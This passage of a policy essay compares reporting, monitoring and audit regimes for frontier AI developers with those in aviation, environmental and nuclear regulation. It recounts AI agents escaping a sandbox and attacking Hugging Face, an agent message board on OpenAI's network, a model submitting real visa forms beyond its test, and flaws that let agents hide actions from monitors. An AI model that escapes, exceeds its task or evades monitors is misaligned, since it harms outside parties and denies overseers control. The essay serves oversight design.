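- James Donato, in a case brought by the game maker Epic, found that Google had failed to preserve chats. He let the jury assume that the missing ones would have hurt Google. The jury found against the company in December 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025.
- Amit Mehta, in the search case, wrote in August 2024 that he was taken aback by how far Google went to "avoid creating a paper trail". He imposed no sanction, because he had already found Google liable without the missing evidence.
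- Leonie Brinkema, in a case on online advertising, wrote in April 2025 that Google's disregard of the rules on evidence and its misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable". She didn't sanction it either, for much the same reason.

Google said that it took its duty to preserve documents seriously, that it had produced millions of them, and that it taught employees about privilege, as other companies do. In 2023, it stopped automatically deleting the chats of employees who were required to preserve them.

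These were competition cases, and nothing in them suggests that Google hid a safety problem. The habit would still be dangerous at an AI developer. OpenAI's responders in July 2026 failed to connect a hacked server with odd behavior that colleagues had seen in May and June. Engineers often discuss strange traffic in a chat, and if the chat is deleted the next day, nobody can find it six weeks later.

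Employees have their own reasons to avoid company records. The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that staff at several developers were discussing their safety worries in encrypted chats and at private dinners. That protects them from their employers but also keeps their observations out of any later investigation.

### How well in-house lawyers monitor

*Executive Lawyers: Gatekeepers or Strategic Officers?* (Morse, Wang and Wu, 2016) found that companies with lawyers on the executive team had 50% fewer compliance breaches and 32% fewer breaches related to monitoring. These figures may overstate the lawyers' effect, since a company that promotes its lawyer may also be improving compliance in other ways. The study also found that monitoring conflicted with the strategic work that executives expect of these lawyers, particularly when their pay depended heavily on the share price. Lawyers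 at frontier developers often hold a lot of equity, so they may face the same conflict.

Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor found in 2011 that executives profited much less from trading their own company's shares if the general counsel had to approve each trade. Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam reported in 2015 that companies with highly paid general counsel had more aggressive accounting, although it mostly stayed within the rules. Lawyers seem good at stopping clear violations, but they may be less useful, or even harmful, when conduct is risky yet legal, as a sandbox escape may well be.

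General Motors shows how a legal department can fail to pass a warning up to its head. Its lawyers could settle lawsuits for less than $5 million without asking the general counsel. Outside lawyers warned the department in 2013 that a jury might punish GM for how it had handled the faulty ignition switch, but the general counsel said he didn't learn of the problem until February 2014.

Part 205 appears to have done little to change such habits. Only the SEC can enforce it, and public cases that rest mainly on it are extremely rare. In a 2022 speech, Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, criticized the agency for not doing enough to set and enforce standards for lawyers. The SEC has sometimes used other rules against lawyers. In 2005, for example, Google's general counsel settled an SEC case over his failure to tell the board that a stock-option plan might be illegal, without admitting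 or denying the findings.

### Whether a stronger duty would keep executives away

An executive who knows that the company's lawyer must report her to the board may stop asking him for advice. California's bar acknowledges a similar risk in its commentary on the life-saving exception to confidentiality. It writes that telling clients about the limits of confidentiality may have "a chilling effect on client communication", and it lets lawyers choose when to tell them.

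Nobody seems to have measured whether executives consulted lawyers less after Part 205 took effect in 2003, or after California turned its permission to escalate into a duty in 2018. Consultation did not obviously collapse, but this is weak evidence that the fear of less consultation is exaggerated, because executives had little reason to change their behavior for a rule that the SEC hardly ever enforced. They might respond differently to a duty with real penalties.

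A duty to escalate would probably not stop executives from consulting lawyers altogether. A frontier developer needs lawyers to file incident reports, sign contracts and answer subpoenas, and an executive who took legal advice has a better defense later. Executives are more likely to keep consulting lawyers but tell them less. Pentalpha did this when it asked for a patent search without mentioning that it had copied the fryer. An executive could similarly ask whether SB 53 covers escapes in general and leave out the one that happened last week. The lawyer would then know of no conduct to report, and the company would have his reassuring answer on file.

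How much an executive holds back from a company lawyer probably depends on where the information goes. The noisy withdrawal proposal would have alerted the SEC, which can punish the company. A duty to tell the board is less threatening to the company, although an executive who is hiding something may fear her directors more than the SEC. So a rule requiring lawyers to report serious safety risks to the board, even when no law has been broken, would probably make executives with something to hide somewhat less candid and have very little effect on the rest. It would not address risks that nobody had mentioned to a lawyer.

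## Rules that reward looking: safe harbours and duties to investigate

A lawyer can escalate a problem only after someone has found it. Regulators in other industries have struggled with this for decades. American aviation regulators forgive people who report their own mistakes, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cuts fines for companies that audit themselves, and nuclear regulators require companies to evaluate possible defects. Researchers have measured how some of these rules affect reporting, but they know much less about how the rules affect whether people look for problems, which is harder to observe.

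### Forgiving the person who reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, because its crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and barely missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports in 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

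1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report of something that went wrong.
2. NASA sends back the strip of the form that carries her name and doesn't keep a copy.
3. Analysts remove other identifying details, look for hazards and warn whoever can fix them.
4. If the FAA learns of the incident some other way and pursues her, she shows the strip. The FAA can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension.

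TinyFish lists the main conditions for protection in a comparison of this system with a newer scheme for AI. The violation must be inadvertent, and the pilot must report it within 10 days. Crimes, accidents and repeat offenders get no protection. Under the FAA's own rules, the 10 days run from when the pilot knew or should have known of the violation, so she gains nothing by declining to check how far she strayed from her assigned altitude. If she checks in time, she can file a report and protect herself.

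NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now receives roughly 100,000 a year.

Airlines have their own version, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. Each report goes to a committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually the union, who must agree on what to do. The committee may send a pilot for training, but if it accepts her report, the FAA doesn't punish her and the airline normally promises not to either. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

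The airline can fix a problem faster than NASA can, because it knows who reported and can ask questions. But staff have to trust their employer. In 2008, American Airlines' reporting program lapsed for a time because the company and the pilots' union couldn't agree on how far it protected pilots from discipline.

These programs probably make flying safer, though nobody has reliably measured by how much. A joint government and industry group calculated that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% in the decade to 2008. But terrain warnings, collision-avoidance systems and better simulators spread in the same years, and so many airlines joined the reporting programs that few are left for comparison. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because it rises both when pilots make more mistakes and when more of them trust the system. The best evidence concerns single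 hazards, such as a confusing chart that somebody redrew after a pilot complained.

A similar promise would help an engineer who fears she left a network port open. She has no license to lose and mostly fears her employer, so an airline-style agreement would help her more than a waiver from the state. Anonymity is also harder to provide at a frontier developer. Hundreds of crews could have written a report about a near miss over Chicago, but only a dozen people may know about an escape from a particular test of an unreleased model.

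AI developers have nothing comparable yet. According to TinyFish, an alliance called SAFE receives AI incident reports itself instead of using an independent body like NASA. It intends to remove identifying details but hasn't started doing so, and it offers no formal protection to companies that disclose incidents.

### Lower fines for companies that audit themselves

The EPA adopted its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. It reduces fines for companies that report their own violations of environmental law, provided that they meet several conditions. A company must, among other things:

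- find the violation through an audit or a regular system for checking compliance
- find it voluntarily, not through monitoring that a law or permit already requires
- disclose it within 21 days of discovery, before a regulator or plaintiff would probably have found it
- correct it, normally within 60 days, and prevent a repeat

If a company meets all the conditions, the EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was, but it can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. If the company found the violation by chance but meets the other conditions, the EPA reduces that part of the fine by only 75%, so companies that look for violations deliberately can save the other 25%.

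The 21 days start when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred. A company can therefore lose the discount if its leaders leave a worried employee's email unanswered for a month.

The EPA pointed to the number of disclosures as a sign of success. In 2004, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared those disclosures with the violations the EPA had found itself. The typical self-reported violation was fairly minor. Companies were more likely to disclose failures to file a report and less likely to disclose illegal emissions.

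The obvious explanation is that companies disclose minor violations and hide serious ones, but there are more innocent possibilities. The EPA presumably concentrates its own searches on serious pollution. Its policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm, so a company that finds one has much less to gain by disclosing it. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but if any of them is right, the number of disclosures is a poor measure of how hard companies are looking.

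Short and Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement measures against them, which suggests that companies disclose more when they think they might be caught. Facilities were also more likely to disclose violations when they had legal immunity for what they disclosed.

Toffel and Short found in 2011 that regulators shifted inspections away from facilities that had disclosed violations, and that those facilities went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Shifting inspections away from them would have been a mistake if the disclosures were only for show. Companies chose whether to disclose, so the ones that did may have been planning to improve anyway. Even so, regulators could learn something useful about a company from its decision to disclose.

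Frontier developers face subpoenas after an attack becomes public, but they have no equivalent of the EPA's inspectors to check their sandboxes routinely. Judging by the EPA's experience, a safe harbor by itself would probably produce many minor reports and few embarrassing ones.

Safe harbors may be worth trying. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, recommends piloting them to encourage candid, early reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had earlier suggested protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested a kind of bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages if they participated in good faith, so that refusing to cooperate would be penalized. However, a developer that isn't looking for problems will report very little, as will one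 that has nothing to report, and the regulator would have to guess which of them deserved its money back.

Safe harbors may also excuse serious faults. A developer could run a reckless test, let its agents attack a hospital, report the attack promptly and avoid any penalty. The EPA avoids this by excluding serious harm, but that exclusion gives a developer the least reason to search its logs when it suspects its agents have done something terrible. A better compromise may be to waive the state's fines for the poor safeguards behind the incident while leaving victims free to claim compensation. The developer would still have to compensate the hospital for its losses and, at least under strict liability, would have to do so whether or not it had investigated.

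Lawmakers would also need to be careful when combining a safe harbor with a duty to monitor. If California required monitoring and copied the EPA's policy word for word, a developer would get no penalty reduction for reporting what its monitors found, because the law already required the monitoring.

### Nuclear suppliers must evaluate, not just report

American nuclear law has long combined a duty to report with a duty to work out whether there is something to report. The rule, 10 CFR Part 21, covers companies that build, own, operate or supply important parts for nuclear facilities. When such a company finds that a component departs from its specification, the following deadlines apply:

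1. It must evaluate whether the departure could create a substantial safety hazard, within 60 days of discovery. If it needs longer, it must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission an interim report by then.
2. If the evaluation finds a reportable defect, someone must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days.
3. That person must see that the commission hears within two days, and gets a written report within 30.

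A supplier that lacks the expertise to do the evaluation has to tell its customers within five working days of realizing this, so that they can do it.

Under the rule, an employee can't decide that an odd measurement is probably fine and move on, because a written procedure requires an evaluation. Directors can't arrange to stay uninformed either, and a director who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the commission personally faces a civil penalty, which can exceed $300,000.

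Part 21 has two weaknesses, though. It defines discovery as the completion of the document that first identifies the problem, so the 60 days don't start until somebody has written it down. And the personal penalty applies only to directors who know about the problem, so directors have a reason to hope the evaluation finds nothing to report, and perhaps to choose evaluators who are likely to find nothing.

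In 2011, the commission's inspector general found that the operators of more than a quarter of American reactors did not normally report defects under Part 21 unless another rule also required it. The inspector general partly blamed confusing guidance. The commission had imposed no significant penalty for such failures in at least eight years.

Part 21's deadlines would be far too long for problems with AI agents. If the rule had covered the team at OpenAI that saw agents on the internet on May 26, 2026, the team would have had until July 25 to finish its evaluation, twelve days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI's new rule allows 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false. An evaluation duty for AI would need a similar deadline for deciding whether to pause a test, and perhaps a few weeks for finding the cause.

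### Logging small problems

Nuclear plants also set a very low threshold for logging problems. Federal rules require plants to identify and correct conditions that could affect safety, and in practice plants ask workers to report almost anything out of order, even a dripping valve. A plant may log thousands of entries a year. A separate group sorts them by importance, usually every day, and assigns the serious ones for investigation.

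With a shared log, the person who notices a problem doesn't have to judge it. The engineer who saw her agent fetch a web page would write one line, and someone who had read the other entries would decide whether it mattered. At OpenAI, nobody connected the events of May, June and July. A shared log would at least have put them in one place.

Logging a problem doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, however. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure. Two years earlier, staff had photographed rust-colored deposits on the lid and attached a picture to a log entry. The owner had a financial reason not to investigate the deposits, and in late 2001 it persuaded the regulator to let it postpone an inspection for several weeks,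 until a convenient shutdown.

GovAI recommends compulsory reporting of AI near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, defines near misses as events that could have caused real harm but didn't. California's reporting threshold is far higher. According to GovAI, state officials said even the Hugging Face attack did not meet it.

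An incident at Anthropic shows what a lower threshold could catch. One of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The mistake was harmless but went on for months, and someone reading a low-threshold log might have spotted the first application long before the model filed the twentieth.

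The US government has also started to ask for such reports. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during training. Hoefer notes that the practices are voluntary.

### Making it a violation not to look

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53 to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models getting around a developer's own security controls.

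A developer that records nothing can still comply with a duty to report. Under a duty to monitor, it breaks the law as soon as it runs a test with the monitoring off, even if the agent does nothing wrong. The state only has to show that the monitor wasn't running, which an inspector can check at any time. It doesn't have to prove that anything escaped or that an executive suspected an escape.

Fines can also add up across violations. In the earlier sandbox example, a single fine of $1 million was far too small to make the company spend $4 million on searching. But if each unmonitored run counted as a separate violation and the authorities caught one in five, a developer that skipped monitoring on 30 runs would expect to pay $6 million in fines, more than the cost of searching.

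OpenAI's proposal defines serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify. The agents' message board probably wouldn't, because it was on OpenAI's own network, and the visa applications probably wouldn't either, because the model seems to have used a public form in the ordinary way. OpenAI also had its own reasons to make the request, since it was already building such monitoring and a law would impose the same cost on its competitors. Still, the proposal could be quite useful, because a company that has to watch for attacks on outsiders must record most of the traffic that would also reveal smaller problems.

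A law that merely required "monitoring" would be easy to satisfy with software that nobody reads. It would need to settle at least these points:

- Which activities count. OpenAI mentioned training and evaluation, but agents that work inside a company on ordinary tasks can get out too.
- What the developer must record, such as network connections, commands and the model's written reasoning, and how long it must keep the records. GovAI wants rules on preserving data and on tracing an action back to the agent responsible.
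- Who or what reads the alerts, and how soon. An alert that sits in a file for six weeks is not much better than none.
- How well the monitor must work. A tester could stage 50 fake escapes without telling the monitoring team and count how many it catches.
- What happens when the monitor fails. The safest rule is that the test stops.

The fourth point is the best protection against turning the duty into paperwork. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Fukushima in which critical safety problems persisted despite formally correct procedures. Similarly, Short and Toffel (2010) found that American factories were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators watched them closely, and less likely when they had a poor record.

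AI monitors can fail in ways that an ordinary audit of documents would miss. When an evaluator from METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have truthfully told an auditor that it monitored its agents, so asking that question would not have revealed the flaw.

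### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois law already requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the law's framework and transparency requirements. If a developer's framework promises to monitor every agent test, the auditor can check whether it did. But if the framework promises only "appropriate oversight", the auditor may find full compliance at a company that monitors its agents very little. A yearly audit is also better at detecting persistent bad practices than at detecting an agent's recent escape.

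California may go further. On November 18, the Governor released recommendations that would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verification organizations would run the tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts.

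CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel behind the recommendations also wants to shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The protection would cover the contract red-teamers whom SB 53 leaves out. The shorter deadline would not encourage developers to look for incidents, and unless lawmakers also change what triggers it, a developer that hasn't "discovered" an incident would face no deadline.

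One of the recommendations might discourage developers from looking for problems. It would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of a model. Much of that evidence would come from the developer's own tests, so testing thoroughly would increase a company's risk of a shutdown order. The plan softens this by requiring officials to use the least restrictive measure that works and by letting developers challenge an order in court. Independent testing helps more, because if someone else is also testing the model, the developer can't avoid the evidence by not looking for it.

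### Who picks the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for work has a reason not to upset it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters. The California panel suggests that state officials could assign auditors to developers, and proposes that the state revoke the licenses of auditors that aren't independent enough.

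An experiment in India provides unusually good evidence for this idea. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors kept reporting levels just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator on a trial of 473 factories, published in 2013. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected accurate readings.

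The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the central fund and the checks. Pollution is also much easier to measure twice than a model's tendency to deceive people. Still, the auditors already had the technical skill to report pollution accurately, and they began to do so once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

### Evaluators inside the company

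Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile begun to let outsiders in voluntarily. The arrangements differ a lot.

At Anthropic, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish.

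OpenAI's first agreements are more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks inside the company from early December, examining how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the lab can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models most likely to misbehave in ways that nobody outside the company has seen.

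NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that staff at another assessor, Apollo Research, must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

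In June 2026, an assessor who could read the engineers' chat might have seen somebody mention the message board, whereas test results alone would have shown only scores.

Transluce has a strong escalation route. It can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee also receives the full, unredacted report, so its directors will hear about a serious flaw from people who don't work for OpenAI's managers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a similar route, and also recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

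Outside evaluators can find flaws in a developer's safeguards. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to review its monitoring. The two researchers found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

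These arrangements depend on the company's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and either company could end an arrangement after a report it disliked. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication, as one way to reassure companies. It also warns that while assessments are voluntary, a developer that invites evaluators in takes on legal risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. Evaluators' notes could end up in court, for example. A law requiring every large developer to host evaluators would remove that disadvantage and make it much harder for a company to remove the evaluators who find the most problems.

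### Internal auditors

A developer could also employ its own auditors and have them report to the board, as the 2023 paper on internal audit proposed. Internal auditors can see information that Anthropic keeps from METR, such as model architecture, and they work at the company all year. They also pose much less risk to trade secrets, so the company has less reason to keep them out.

The weakness of internal auditors is that the company pays them. Under the profession's standards, the board rather than the chief executive should approve the head auditor's appointment, pay and budget. This protects auditors from managers, but not from a board that would rather not hear about problems. There may also be too few people who understand both auditing and AI agents. Internal auditors are probably most useful when someone outside the company can check their work, much as the Gujarat regulator checked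 the readings.

The table compares how the designs are likely to affect the reporting of known problems and the search for new ones. The entries for the AI proposals are judgments, since nobody has measured either effect.

| Design | Passing on known problems | Searching for unknown problems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for the person who reports (aviation) | Strong | Modest; removes a reason not to check one's own mistakes | Large numbers of reports; effect on accidents unproven |
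| Lower fines for self-audits (EPA) | Moderate, mostly for minor violations | Modest without inspections, stronger with them | Several studies of who disclosed and what |
| Duty to evaluate, with personal penalties (nuclear) | Strong if enforced | Follows up known signs; doesn't create new ones | Inspector general found widespread neglect |
| Low-threshold log (nuclear) | Strong, if someone reads it | Helps people connect small signs | Long use, but no clean measurement |
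| Duty to monitor AI training and tests (proposed) | Little by itself | Strong, if someone tests the monitors | None yet |
| Annual compliance audit (Illinois) | Weak | Moderate; depends on what the framework promises | None yet for AI |
| Auditors assigned by the state (proposed in California) | Strong for what the auditor finds | Strong | Good trial in another field |
| Evaluators admitted by consent | Moderate; depends on access to staff | Strong within the agreed scope | A few pilots, which found real flaws |
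| Internal audit reporting to the board | Moderate | Moderate; depends on budget and independence | Little for AI |
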